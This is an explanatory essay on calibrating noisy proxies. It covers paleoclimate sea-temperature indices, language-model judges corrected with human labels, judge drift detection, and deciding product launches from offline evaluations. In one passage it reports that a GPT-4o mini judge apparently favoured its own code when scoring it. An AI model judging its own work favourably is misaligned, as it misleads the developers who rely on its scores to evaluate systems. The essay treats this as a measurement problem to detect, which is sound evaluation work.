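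Saturation can also distort differences between places. The western tropical Pacific is normally several degrees warmer than the east, but the contrast shrinks during an El Niño. Some researchers had concluded that in the Pliocene, about three million years ago, this contrast was 3 to 4 degrees smaller than in recent centuries, as if El Niño had been permanent. A proxy that saturates makes the warm side look too cool but doesn't affect the cool side, so the contrast looks smaller than it was. In McClymont's comparison, switching from the straight line to BAYSPLINE raised the Pliocene temperature at a South China Sea site by 1.67 degrees and lowered it at an eastern Pacific site by 0.23, which widened the contrast between them by 1.9 degrees.

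Tierney and colleagues recalculated the Pliocene contrast with BAYSPLINE and found it only 0.9 degrees smaller than the preindustrial one, with a 95 percent range of 0.1 to 1.9. That rules out a permanent El Niño by their definition. The new calibration explains only part of the revision, because they also averaged more sites and compared a shorter period.

An index based on a different molecule can measure slightly higher temperatures. Novak, McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *UK'38ME Expands the linear dynamic range of the alkenone sea surface temperature*, calibrated a similar index for alkenones with 38 carbon atoms on 171 core tops. It stayed linear up to 29.5 °C, about the warmest water they could sample, and earlier measurements on algae and seawater suggest it reaches its maximum of 1 at 31 or 32 °C. These alkenones were only about 30 percent as abundant in the samples as the usual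 ones, so the mud takes more work to clean.

### Temperatures hotter than any modern sea

For hotter periods, researchers often use TEX86, which comes from archaea, single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria. Their membranes contain fats known as GDGTs, and in warmer water a larger share of these have several rings in their structure. The numbers below count the rings, and cren′ is a variant of another ringed GDGT, crenarchaeol:

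TEX86 = (GDGT-2 + GDGT-3 + cren′) / (GDGT-1 + GDGT-2 + GDGT-3 + cren′)

This ratio cannot exceed 1 either, but it has room to rise in water where the alkenone index has stopped. The difficulty is that nobody can observe which temperatures its highest values represent. Dunkley Jones, Eley and colleagues (2020), in *OPTiMAL*, give the original straight-line calibration from 2002, in which SST is sea surface temperature:

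TEX86 = 0.015 × SST + 0.28

In 2010, Kim and colleagues published a calibration that uses the logarithm of the ratio:

SST = 68.4 × log₁₀(TEX86) + 38.6

| TEX86 | Linear calibration (°C) | Logarithmic calibration (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.7 | 18.0 |
| 0.6 | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| 0.7 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| 0.8 | 34.7 | 32.0 |
| 0.9 | 41.3 | 35.5 |

The two calibrations agree at 28 °C, near the warm end of the modern ocean, but differ by almost six degrees at a ratio of 0.9. They also give different amounts of warming. If the ratio in an ancient tropical sea rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the straight line gives a warming of 6.7 degrees and the curve only 3.5. Later linear calibrations have other coefficients but also continue in a straight line beyond the data.

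Fokkema (2023) argues for the curve in *Polar amplification of orbital-scale climate variability in the early Eocene greenhouse world*. In modern core tops, GDGT-1 starts to decline somewhere above 15 to 20 °C while the other compounds in the TEX86 ratio keep increasing. Both changes raise the ratio, so it should rise faster per degree in warm water, and a given increase should represent less warming. The straight line Fokkema tested also overestimated temperatures for core tops with high ratios.

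Fokkema also argues that archaea adapt to heat mainly through compounds that the TEX86 ratio leaves out, so the ratio should become less sensitive to temperature. But that would favour the opposite correction, because if the ratio rose less with each degree, a given rise would mean more warming than the straight-line calibration indicates.

Fokkema acknowledges that the curve also has faults. One is that it understates variation in temperature, a common problem when researchers fit temperature to a noisy proxy. Tierney and Tingley's method, BAYSPAR, instead fits straight lines to data from the modern places whose ratios are closest to the ancient ratio. For ratios far above any in today's ocean, it has to extend a line from the few warmest places.

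Both calibrations may also use temperatures from the wrong depth. Many of the archaea live well below the surface, and Fokkema infers that the compounds at one tropical Atlantic site came from depths of 50 to 200 metres. The temperature difference between the tropics and the poles is smaller at depth, so a calibration against surface temperatures can overestimate the temperature change that corresponds to a given change in the ratio.

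Laboratory cultures cannot settle the shape of the curve. According to Dunkley Jones and colleagues, different strains respond differently to heat, and the mix of strains in the sea also changes with temperature. Nobody knows which strains dominated an ocean 50 million years ago.

### Communities with no modern match

An older method directly uses the fossils of foraminifera, single-celled plankton whose shells sink into the mud. Different species prefer different waters, so a rule called a transfer function can convert the percentages of species in a sample into a temperature. One common kind finds the core-top samples most similar to the fossil sample and averages the temperatures at those places.

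The search needs a measure of difference. A widely used one is

d = Σ(√p − √q)²

where p and q are a species' shares of the two samples and the sum runs over all species. Identical samples score 0, and samples with no species in common score 2.

Suppose the core tops come from just two places. At 28 °C the plankton are 80 percent species A and 20 percent species B, and at 10 °C they are 10 percent A and 90 percent B. A fossil sample with 75 percent A and 25 percent B is at a distance of only 0.004 from the warm sample, so an estimate of 28 °C is reasonable. Another fossil sample has 5 percent A, 5 percent B and 90 percent of a species C that is missing from both core tops. Its distance is 1.40 from the warm sample and 1.43 from the cold one. The search still returns 28 °C because it always picks the nearest modern sample, but the large distance is a sign that the match is meaningless.

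Analysts usually choose a cut-off from the distances among modern samples and discard or flag fossil samples beyond it. The cut-off does not help if a past sea was hotter than any today but had familiar species. The method estimates temperature by averaging modern values, so its estimate can never exceed the warmest of them, and that sea would look like today's tropics.

Dunkley Jones and colleagues applied the same kind of warning to the fats of archaea. They measured distance with all six commonly reported compounds:

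D² = Σ (x − y)² / variance

Here x and y are the amounts of a compound in the two samples, and the variance is that compound's variance across the whole dataset. Dividing by it stops the most variable compounds from dominating the result.

TEX86 alone cannot provide this warning, because it reduces the six measurements to one number. For example, two samples could each contain 6 percent GDGT-1 and a combined 14 percent of the other three compounds in the ratio, so both would have a TEX86 of 0.7. But GDGT-0, which the ratio leaves out, could make up 60 percent of the fats in the first sample and 10 percent in the second. If every modern sample with a ratio of 0.7 resembles the first, the second has no modern equivalent, even though its TEX86 is ordinary.

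A close match is only weak support for a temperature estimate, although a large distance to the nearest match is a good reason to distrust one. When the team estimated each modern sample's temperature from its nearest match, the typical error was 4.5 °C, compared with a spread of 10.0 °C among all the samples. Some close matches came from waters with very different temperatures.

### Neighbours in the test set

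Researchers commonly verify sediment calibrations by holding out some core tops at random. Telford and Birks pointed out in 2005 that this practice is flawed because a held-out core top usually has close neighbours in the data used for fitting. The sea changes gradually from place to place, so neighbouring samples share salinity, nutrients and currents as well as temperature. A search for similar plankton will find the neighbours and return the right temperature, even if nutrients determined which species lived there.

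For foraminifera in the Atlantic, Telford and Birks estimated that the true prediction error was about double the published figures. If the published error is 1 degree, doubling it widens the 95 percent range from about ±2 degrees to about ±4, which is larger than a 3-degree ice-age cooling. The remedy is to hold out a whole region, or to remove every sample within some distance of the one being tested. This makes the scores worse, but the test is closer to the real task, since a fossil sample from a different climate has no such nearby samples.

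The problem may affect newer methods too. Dunkley Jones and colleagues developed a method that learns a flexible relation between the six compounds and temperature. They tested it by holding out 85 of 854 core tops at random, and repeated the draw ten times. Repeating the draw averages out luck, but each draw still leaves neighbours of the held-out core tops in the fitting data. The method's error was 3.6 °C for temperatures below 30 °C, compared with about 6 °C for methods that use TEX86. Some of that improvement may come from the neighbours, because a flexible method can exploit local resemblances that a single line cannot.

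### A summer record read as a yearly one

Researchers disagree about whether the world warmed or cooled over most of the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago. In 2013 Marcott and colleagues combined 73 proxy records, most of them from the sea floor, and found that the world cooled by about 0.7 degrees over the five thousand years before industrialisation. The following year, a comparison with climate models found that the models simulated about 0.5 degrees of warming over the Holocene as ice sheets shrank and greenhouse gases increased.

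One possible explanation is that many of the proxies record summer temperatures. Early in the Holocene, the Earth's orbit gave the Northern Hemisphere more sunlight in summer than it gets now, and less in winter. Suppose summers then were 2 degrees warmer than in 1800 and winters 3 degrees colder. The annual average would have risen by half a degree by 1800, but a proxy that forms only in summer would show 2 degrees of cooling. Anyone who read it as an annual average would get the direction of the trend wrong.

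There is good evidence that some alkenone records are seasonal. The BAYSPLINE core tops show this seasonality in the North Atlantic, the North Pacific and the Mediterranean, where the calibration estimates the temperature of particular months. *Refinement and application of a new paleotemperature estimation technique*, an early study of alkenones in mud, had already matched them to the season when the algae bloom, which it assumed was summer at high latitudes.

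The problem is easy to miss in a calibration on core tops. Places with warm summers today mostly have warm years too, so an index that depends only on summer temperature also fits the annual average well. The fit doesn't show that summer and winter temperatures can move in opposite directions over time.

In 2021 Bova and colleagues estimated the seasonal bias of individual ocean records from their behaviour in the previous warm period, more than 115,000 years ago. After they removed this bias, the annual average temperature rose through the Holocene, as in the models. Critics, including two of the researchers who produced the 2013 reconstruction, objected that the correction assumes a linear relation between sunlight and temperature. The dispute remains unresolved. Seasonal growth is well established in certain seas, but it may not explain the whole global disagreement, and the models could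 also be missing something. A researcher who picks a season because it reconciles proxies with models also risks choosing the target with hindsight, as with the Rocky Mountain tree rings.

### Separate records or a joint calibration

Researchers could calibrate proxies that cover the same period against one another as well as against modern temperatures, but they seldom do. In *Paleoclimate Proxies and the Benefits of Disunity*, the philosopher of science Watkins (2024) argues that keeping the records separate has advantages. She does not claim that these advantages are why researchers do it, or that they outweigh the costs. The one exception to this practice she found compared plant and mammal fossils as proxies for rainfall. Some of the mammals had no clear living equivalents, which made calibration against modern conditions especially difficult.

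Her main argument is that proxies can check each other only if they are independent. Suppose proxy A gives temperatures 3 degrees too low in a hot period. If a researcher adjusts proxy B to match A in that period, B will also be 3 degrees too low, and their agreement will no longer be evidence of accuracy. Without that adjustment, the gap between them would reveal the error.

Separate records can agree and still be wrong. Earlier studies of the warm western Pacific in the Pliocene used either species counts or the ratio of magnesium to calcium in plankton shells, and both methods indicated that the water had been no warmer than in recent centuries. Tierney and colleagues attribute this agreement to two unrelated errors that both lowered the estimates. Species counts cannot give temperatures above the modern range, and the magnesium estimates were not corrected for a rise in seawater's own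 magnesium-to-calcium ratio since the Pliocene. When adjusted for that rise, the magnesium temperatures agreed well with those from TEX86 and alkenones.

Watkins also warns that combining proxies compounds errors that nobody can yet measure. If two proxies each have an error of 2 degrees, a researcher who assumes the errors are independent will report an error of 1.4 degrees for their average, which is too small if the proxies share some of the error. Keeping the records apart does not remove this danger. Watkins describes how researchers often draw several records on one graph and judge by eye whether they agree. Anyone reading such a graph still has to guess how much error the records share, but does so without stating a number.

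Combining proxies is most justified when one of them depends on two things. *Joint Proxy Inversion for Robust Paleoenvironmental Reconstruction* proposes specifying how each proxy responds to every known influence, then searching for the environments that fit all the measurements together. Its example uses magnesium and oxygen in the shells of foraminifera. The shells' δ18O rises when the water cools, but also when ice sheets grow, because the ice leaves heavy oxygen behind in the sea.

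Each degree of cooling adds about 0.22 per mil to the oxygen isotope value of the shells. If a shell record rises by 1.5 per mil, temperature alone would require a cooling of 6.8 degrees. If magnesium in the same shells indicates 3 degrees, cooling accounts for 0.66 per mil and the remaining 0.84 reflects a change in the seawater. Separating the two effects requires both measurements. Watkins's argument for independence is weak here, because the oxygen record was never an independent measure of temperature. However, any error in the magnesium temperature passes into the seawater estimate. Researchers can check the result by leaving one proxy, such as the alkenones, out of the joint calculation and comparing it afterwards.

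Watkins extends her argument to data archives. In a large public archive of past climate data, she found that the calibration used to calculate temperatures was named for only 6 of 17 magnesium datasets from bottom-dwelling foraminifera and 8 of 23 coral datasets. She suggests that these gaps may be useful because they discourage people from reusing data with poorly understood errors.

An alkenone record from the northwest Pacific puts this to the test. In their 2026 paper, Novak and colleagues found that a different archive had labelled its values as UK′37 when they were really an older index, UK37, which also counts alkenones with four double bonds:

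UK37 = ([C37:2] − [C37:4]) / ([C37:2] + [C37:3] + [C37:4])

If a sample contains 40 percent of the two-bond alkenone, 50 percent of the three-bond one and 10 percent of the four-bond one, UK′37 is 0.44 and UK37 is 0.30. The core-top line converts 0.44 to 12.1 °C and 0.30 to 7.8 °C, so mislabelling the UK37 value as UK′37 makes the temperature estimate more than 4 °C too low. Several later studies applied UK′37 calibrations to the mislabelled values.

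Reuse did spread the error, as Watkins feared. But the cause was a faulty description of the data, and any user could have noticed the error if the description had included the original concentrations and the formula. Novak and colleagues also compared the record with newer measurements from the same site and a neighbouring one, and discovered that the original instrument had exaggerated the range of temperatures. They could make this comparison because those records were separate and other researchers had published them in a reusable form.

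## Language-model judges calibrated on human labels

Nobody can directly measure the temperature of a Pliocene sea, but a chatbot developer can ask an expert to assess any answer the chatbot gives. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language-model judge score thousands of answers and pay for human labels on a few hundred. They then use the labelled answers to correct the judge's scores on the rest.

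### Correcting many scores with a few labels

The simplest correction measures the judge's average error on the labelled answers and subtracts it from the overall average. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

corrected average = average judge score on all answers − average of (judge score − human label) on the labelled answers

Suppose a language-model judge accepts 80 percent of 10,000 answers. Experts check 200 of these answers, chosen at random, and accept 136, whereas the judge accepted 156. The judge's acceptance rate in the sample is therefore 10 percentage points too high, and subtracting this from 80 percent gives a corrected estimate of 70 percent.

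The experts' labels alone would have given 136 in 200, or 68 percent. Neither method is biased. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves this for the corrected estimate at any sample size, if the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same population. It also gives a formula for the random error.

The error is small when the judge and the experts usually agree. If the judge wrongly accepted 24 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 4, the 95 percent range is about ±5.1 points, compared with ±6.5 for the labels alone. Experts would have to label about 330 answers to match that precision without the judge.

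A poor judge makes the estimate worse. If it disagreed with the experts on 30 percent of the answers, with the same average error, the range would widen to ±7.5 points. A later version of the method, which Fiedler tested, avoids this by giving a noisy judge's scores less weight.

### The same flags, two different answers

Developers save more if they can reuse old labels for a new system, but then the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from different populations.

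Suppose a judge flags 90 percent of bad outputs and 20 percent of good ones. Developers calibrate it on 1,000 outputs, half of them bad. It flags 450 bad outputs and 100 good ones, so a flagged output has an 82 percent chance of being bad (450 in 550) and an unflagged one has an 11 percent chance (50 in 450).

They then use the judge on a better system, only 10 percent of whose outputs are bad. It flags 90 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest:

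0.90 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.27

The developers see that the judge flags 27 percent, but they don't know how many outputs are bad. One way to estimate this is to carry over the chances from the calibration:

0.27 × 0.82 + 0.73 × 0.11 = 0.30

Another is to carry over the judge's error rates. If a share b of the outputs is bad, the judge flags 0.20 + 0.70b of them, so

b = (0.27 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.10

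Prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives a third estimate, 22 percent. The judge flagged 55 percent of the calibration outputs when 50 percent were bad, so the method subtracts 5 points from 27 percent.

Only the estimate based on the error rates is correct here. The 30 percent estimate is too close to the calibration set's rate of 50 percent, for the same reason that a least-squares temperature reconstruction varies too little. The squared correlation between flags and bad outputs was about 0.5 in the calibration set, so the estimate falls by only 20 points when the real rate falls by 40.

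But carrying over the judge's error rates can also give a wrong estimate. Suppose the judge flags answers that cite no source. The new system cites sources more often, so the judge flags only 27 percent of its answers, but an answer without a source is still bad 82 percent of the time and an answer with one 11 percent of the time. In this case 30 percent of the outputs are bad, but the error-rate formula still gives 10 percent. The formula is wrong because the judge's error rates have changed. The judge now catches only 73 percent of bad outputs and wrongly flags 7 percent of good ones.

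The calibration data and the 27 percent are identical in both cases, so the developers cannot calculate which case they are in. They can find out by collecting new human labels for a few flagged outputs, because a third of the flagged outputs are bad in the first case and more than four-fifths are bad in the second.

### What has to stay fixed

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out what each correction assumes.

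| Correction | What must be the same in both settings |
|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | The difference between human label and judge verdict |
| Carrying over the chance that an output is good or bad | How likely each label is, given the judge's verdict |
| Carrying over the error rates | How likely each verdict is, given the human label |

They prefer the error-rate correction, which epidemiologists have long used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They argue that developers usually keep the same judge and instructions while the share of correct answers changes from one dataset to the next. When they simulated such a change, only the error-rate correction stayed unbiased. However, the simulation assumed fixed error rates, so it does not show whether real judges' error rates stay fixed across datasets.

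Landesberg and Narayan tested the claim on real comparisons between chatbot answers. They varied the share of wins in the calibration data from 30 to 70 percent while keeping it at about 51 percent in the test data. The error-rate correction was off by less than 0.007 on average. Their method, which carries over the expected label for each score, was off by 0.14 at either extreme. When the shares matched, their method was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032 for the error-rate correction, partly because it uses the judge's graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. This experiment also favours the error-rate correction by design, because changing only the mix of wins and losses leaves the judge's error rates unchanged.

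Even when its assumption holds, that correction magnifies random errors as well as the signal, because it divides by 0.70. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be right at least 85 percent of the time before the correction gives a better estimate than averaging the human labels. The 85 percent figure is for the most favourable case, with half the answers correct and unlimited judge scores. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

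### When neither stays fixed

A new system can change both the share of bad outputs and the kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose its bad outputs are also subtler, so the judge catches only 60 percent of them. If 10 percent of outputs are bad, the judge flags 24 percent of all outputs. The error-rate formula then puts the share of bad outputs at 6 percent, and the carried-over chances put it at 28 percent.

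Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt may affect a judge differently in different datasets. They suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers and combining the results. This helps if the error rates are stable within each group.

There is good evidence that a judge's performance often varies between the systems it evaluates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares judges of harmful answers with human labels, reports that judges validated on one model's outputs do worse on another's. Fiedler found an especially clear case on biology questions, where the same judge had a Youden's J of 0.53 for one model and 0.18 for another.

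The error-rate formula also divides by J, so a low J magnifies the effect of any change in the judge's errors. If such a change adds 4.5 points to the share of flagged outputs, the estimate moves by 6.4 points when J is 0.70 and by 25 points when J is 0.18. In one comparison from Fiedler's biology data, sharing a calibration between two models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

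On mathematics questions, one judge had similar values of J for the two models, 0.64 and 0.67, so sharing a calibration was easier to defend. But Fiedler needed labels for both models to find that out. Developers who check the assumption therefore have to collect some of the labels that sharing was meant to avoid.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation, reuses a calibration for new versions of a system but requires some human labels to check each version.

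The main experiment used five versions of a chatbot on 4,961 prompts. The base version ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. A second version differed only in its random seed, a third had different standing instructions, a fourth used a larger Llama model, and a fifth gave deliberately poor and confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 provided the ground truth as a score from 0 to 1.

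Calibration starts with labelled answers from the base version. A smooth curve first combines the judge's score and the answer's length into a single index. Isotonic regression then converts the index into an expected label that never falls as the index rises. If three equally large groups of answers, ordered from lowest to highest index, have average labels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, isotonic regression gives the last two groups 0.65 each. This smooths out accidental reversals and preserves the overall average.

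Calibration improved the ranking of the versions only modestly. Across all the sample sizes and label budgets, raw judge scores ranked 90.9 percent of pairs correctly. Calibrating on the score alone raised this to 91.8 percent, and including length raised it to 94.4 percent. The 99 percent reported for a 5 percent label budget comes from the largest sample. The five versions make only ten pairs, and four of those include the deliberately bad version, which should be easy to tell apart from the others.

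Calibration improved the estimated scores much more, reducing their typical error from 0.083 to between 0.02 and 0.03. The 95 percent intervals around the raw averages missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. With thousands of scores, these intervals are very narrow, but they are centred on the judge's average instead of GPT-5's.

The calibration rule is estimated from a limited number of labels, so the intervals must account for its uncertainty as well as being recentred. Intervals that ignored this uncertainty contained the true value only 15 to 52 percent of the time. Landesberg and Narayan refitted the rule on 2,000 random resamples of the data and corrected each estimate by the rule's average remaining error on the labelled answers, much as in prediction-powered inference. Their intervals then contained the true value about 95 percent of the time. The figures for error and coverage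 exclude the deliberately bad version, for which calibration was not expected to work.

### The mean-residual test

To check whether the calibration works for a new version, the developers label a random sample of its answers and subtract the calibrated prediction from each label to get the residuals. If the residuals average zero, the calibrated scores give the right average for that version.

The deliberately unhelpful version failed with a mean residual of −0.31 but still ranked last. Landesberg and Narayan recommend withholding the estimated score of a version that fails, or recalibrating with labels from that version. Subtracting 0.31 would correct the average but not the scores of individual answers.

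This failure was easy to detect. The recommended sample is 50 to 200 labels for each version. If the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure), 100 labels would measure their average to within about ±0.04. That is enough to detect a bias of 0.31, but a bias of 0.02 would usually be missed, and developers may be choosing between versions that differ by no more than that. Detecting a bias of 0.02 reliably would take about 800 labels.

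The test found a subtler problem in a separate experiment on code, where automated checks supplied the ground truth. When GPT-4o mini judged its own programs, the mean residual was −0.065, which suggests that it favoured its own work.

A developer can look for errors that cancel out by averaging the residuals separately in each tenth of the score range, but each of the ten tests then has fewer labels.

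Using GPT-5 for the expensive labels is another weakness of the main experiment. The judge and GPT-5 are both OpenAI models and may share preferences that people don't have. If so, their agreement would overstate the judge's accuracy.

Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, give an extreme example of misleading agreement. They used the first 50 characters of two chatbots' answers to predict whether one chatbot had refused a request and the other had not. The prediction scored 0.985 against labels from a keyword search of the same 50 characters, but 0.592 against a judge's reading of the full answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One chatbot often opened with a stock phrase about its thinking process and refused only later, which caused errors in both the prediction and the keyword search. The judge's labels were disputable, but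 a more controlled experiment on factual questions also found a large gap when both measures used only the first 50 characters. The gap mostly disappeared once they used 120 or more.

Even with better labels, the mean-residual test cannot certify a new setting without fresh labels from that setting. Afrin and Shihab examined the difference in accuracy between the old task and the new one as a possible warning sign. It correlated only weakly with how badly a calibration failed (0.25, which could have been due to chance), and measuring it also requires labels from the new task.

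Those labels may be more useful for recalibration. Afrin and Shihab used 16 labels from the new task to fit a rule with one adjustable number. This rule did harm in 9 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for a rule carried over from the old task. Their test sets had only 24 items per task and most of the judges were small models, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that a few labels from the task at hand can be more useful than a larger set from a different task.

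### When the judge changes

A calibration can also fail because the judge changes. Many judges are commercial models that a provider can update without notice. If a chatbot's average score then falls, its developers can't tell whether the chatbot got worse or the judge became stricter. Researchers had the same difficulty on the Yukon hillside, where part of the trees' apparent divergence may have come from the thermometer record.

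*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with anchors, a fixed set of old answers with human ratings. The current judge rescores an anchor at regular intervals. The answers and their human ratings stay the same, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from the judge.

Developers who watch such a gap continuously need a statistical test that accounts for repeated checks, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. When Li repeated an ordinary test at the 5 percent level after every new anchor score, the test raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

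Li's alternative works like a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit and repeatedly stakes part of the balance on the judge having become, for example, harsher. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the balance ever reaches 100, which would trigger a false alarm, is at most 1 in 100, however long the betting continues. Li ran ten such series, one for each direction of change on each of five rating scales, so the overall chance of a false alarm was at most 10 percent. The observed rate was 3 percent.

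Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 chatbot answers, built from stored scores, and changed the judge after the first 300. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five answers, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs, typically taking about 500 answers. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every twenty answers, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs.

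The method did not identify the chatbot as the cause in any of these runs, but a lenient judge could hardly have led to that mistake, because the chatbot's alarm responds only to falling scores. Stricter instructions for the judge were a harder test because they lowered most scores and could set off both alarms. Li's rule identifies the judge as the cause if the anchor alarm goes off before the chatbot's alarm or within a set delay after it. With a delay of 300 answers, the rule correctly identified the judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 120 when Li repeated the experiment on summaries of online posts.

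In half of those runs the chatbot had also become worse, but the rule still flags only the judge. Li reasons that nobody should trust the chatbot's scores until the judge has been recalibrated. Developers also need to renew the anchors occasionally, because people's standards for a good answer can change.

Anchors do not replace the mean-residual test. They would have missed the problem with the deliberately unhelpful chatbot, because the judge had not changed. It was scoring a new kind of answer badly, and a fixed set of old answers includes none of that kind.

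### Distinctions the judge never made

Suppose a judge scores every answer 0.8, and half the answers are good. Calibration converts each score to 0.5, which is the correct average, but the scores still don't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Li compared a cheap judge with a stronger one. For helpfulness, the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.81, and the cheap judge's scores were merely too high. For verbosity, the correlation was only 0.23. Calibration reduced the cheap judge's error by 19 percent for helpfulness and 49 percent for verbosity. The less informative verbosity score therefore appeared to benefit more, but most of its gain came from correcting a large average error. Li concludes that calibration cannot add resolution that a judge's scores never had.

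Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, found the same limit in a comparison with human ratings. They tested 17 calibration methods with four judges and five datasets. Fourteen significantly reduced the error, but the median rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration. A rule that never lowers its estimate as the score rises cannot reverse the order of two answers. Landesberg and Narayan's method can reverse it because it also uses length, which the judge's score doesn't include.

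Adding judges can supply more information but requires more labels. Seven judges that each answer yes or no can produce 128 patterns of answers, so a few hundred labels leave many patterns with little or no data. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared a separate estimate for every pattern with simpler ways of combining the judges. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons on real data. Separate estimates did better on an artificial task where the right answer depended on a combination of six judges' answers, once there were enough labels to cover the patterns.

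## Shipping product changes on offline evaluations alone

Developers can't tell from accurate average scores whether a new prompt or a different model will help their users. They usually find out by running an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. These tests often run for weeks. An offline evaluation is quicker because it scores both versions on a fixed set of tasks, without involving users.

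Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out when a team could skip the A/B test and decide whether to ship a product change using only its offline score. The team would base the decision on a log of past product changes, which records how much each one moved the offline score and its measured effect on users.

His main example is a customer-support chatbot. Offline, a judge decides whether each reply resolves the customer's problem within company policy. The outcome that matters is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a human agent and who don't come back within seven days.

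### Four kinds of agreement

Schultzberg distinguishes four levels at which an evaluation can be valid.

| Level | What the evidence compares | Typical finding |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Single replies | The judge agrees with experts about which replies are correct |
| Cross-system | Whole models | A benchmark ranks models as people do |
| Unit | Users within one experiment | The change affects the outcome only through the score |
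| Trial | Past changes | Changes that raised the score also helped users |

Most validation of judges is at the output level, but the team needs trial-level evidence, which shows whether changes that raise the judge's scores also improve customer outcomes. Suppose the judge's ratings match the experts' on every reply, and a new prompt makes more replies correct by making them longer. Some customers may give up reading and ask for a human agent, so the change could do harm even though the judge rated every reply accurately.

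Cross-system evidence has a different weakness. Models of very different ability are easy to rank, so ranking them correctly is little evidence that an evaluation can predict the effect of a small edit to one model's prompt. Unit-level evidence is usually unavailable for offline evaluations because the tasks they score aren't linked to the users in the A/B test.

### When the surrogate improves and patients die

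The last two levels come from medicine, where a trial may measure a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, in place of survival. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion. The surrogate must predict the true outcome, and once the surrogate's history is known, the rate of that outcome must not depend on which treatment a patient received.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed that a plausible surrogate can fail badly. Doctors hoped that suppressing the extra heartbeats some people have after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths. The trial randomised patients in whom a drug had already suppressed these beats. According to Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, 63 of 755 patients given flecainide or encainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats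 but more than doubled the death rate, so they must have affected survival in some other way.

Meeting Prentice's criterion would not be enough for the team, though. Schultzberg proves that unit-level and trial-level validity are independent, so an evaluation can have either without the other. The first half of his proof uses changes like these, all equally common:

| Change | Effect on score | Outcome gained per point of score | Effect on outcome |
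|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Each change affects the outcome only through the score, so Prentice's criterion holds in all four experiments. But the effect of one point on the outcome differs between changes. The chance of harm is one half whether the score rises by 1 or by 2, so the score doesn't help in deciding whether to ship the next change.

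In the second half of the proof, every change moves the score and the outcome by the same amount, but each user's score also contains random noise. Because of this noise, knowing which version a user had helps to predict the outcome even when the score is known. Prentice's criterion therefore fails in every experiment, although the two effects are always equal.

Something similar happened at Meta, where Darmon and colleagues tested a model that predicts, immediately, a payment outcome that takes more than 60 days to observe. The predictions were imprecise for individual users. But across 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, the predicted effects explained 82 percent of the variance in the measured ones and had the same sign in 23 cases. Meta now uses the prediction for the direction of an effect but not for its size. (Meta slightly altered these figures too.)

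### Noise in the log

A single past change can't establish a trial-level relation, so the team needs many. Both of the effects in its log contain noise, because each evaluation has a limited number of tasks and each A/B test a limited number of users. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

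In the support example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, so the reliability is 0.8. The true effects on the share of resolved problems have a variance of 0.09 and the noise has the same, so the reliability is 0.5. If the squared correlation between the true effects is 0.6, the team will observe

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

The team might then abandon a useful evaluation. Schultzberg's correction subtracts the noise variances, which the team can estimate from the size of each test. Here it reduces the observed variances from 5 and 0.18 to 4 and 0.09. The covariance between the two effects is about 0.465, so the squared correlation is 0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24 before the correction and 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6 after it.

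The correction works only if the two kinds of noise are independent, and they may not be if the judge scores the same conversations that the A/B test measures. When the errors had a correlation of 0.5 in Schultzberg's simulation, the corrected estimate averaged 0.98 instead of 0.6.

If a log contains only changes that passed an earlier offline check, the scores cover a narrower range, so subtracting the noise can remove more variance than is left. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the method then gives a perfect correlation when the true squared correlation is 0.6. His correction for this requires the team to know what the earlier check was.

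### Ship, test or kill

With the corrected figures, the team can predict the effect of a new change on users. In percentage points, the prediction for the support chatbot is

predicted effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (observed change in score − 0.5)

Here 0.05 is the average effect of past changes on users, and 0.5 is their average effect on the score. The true effects scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22. If they follow a normal distribution, the team can calculate the chance that a change is useless or harmful. It ships the change if that chance is at most 10 percent, drops it if the chance of a benefit is at most 10 percent, and otherwise runs an A/B test.

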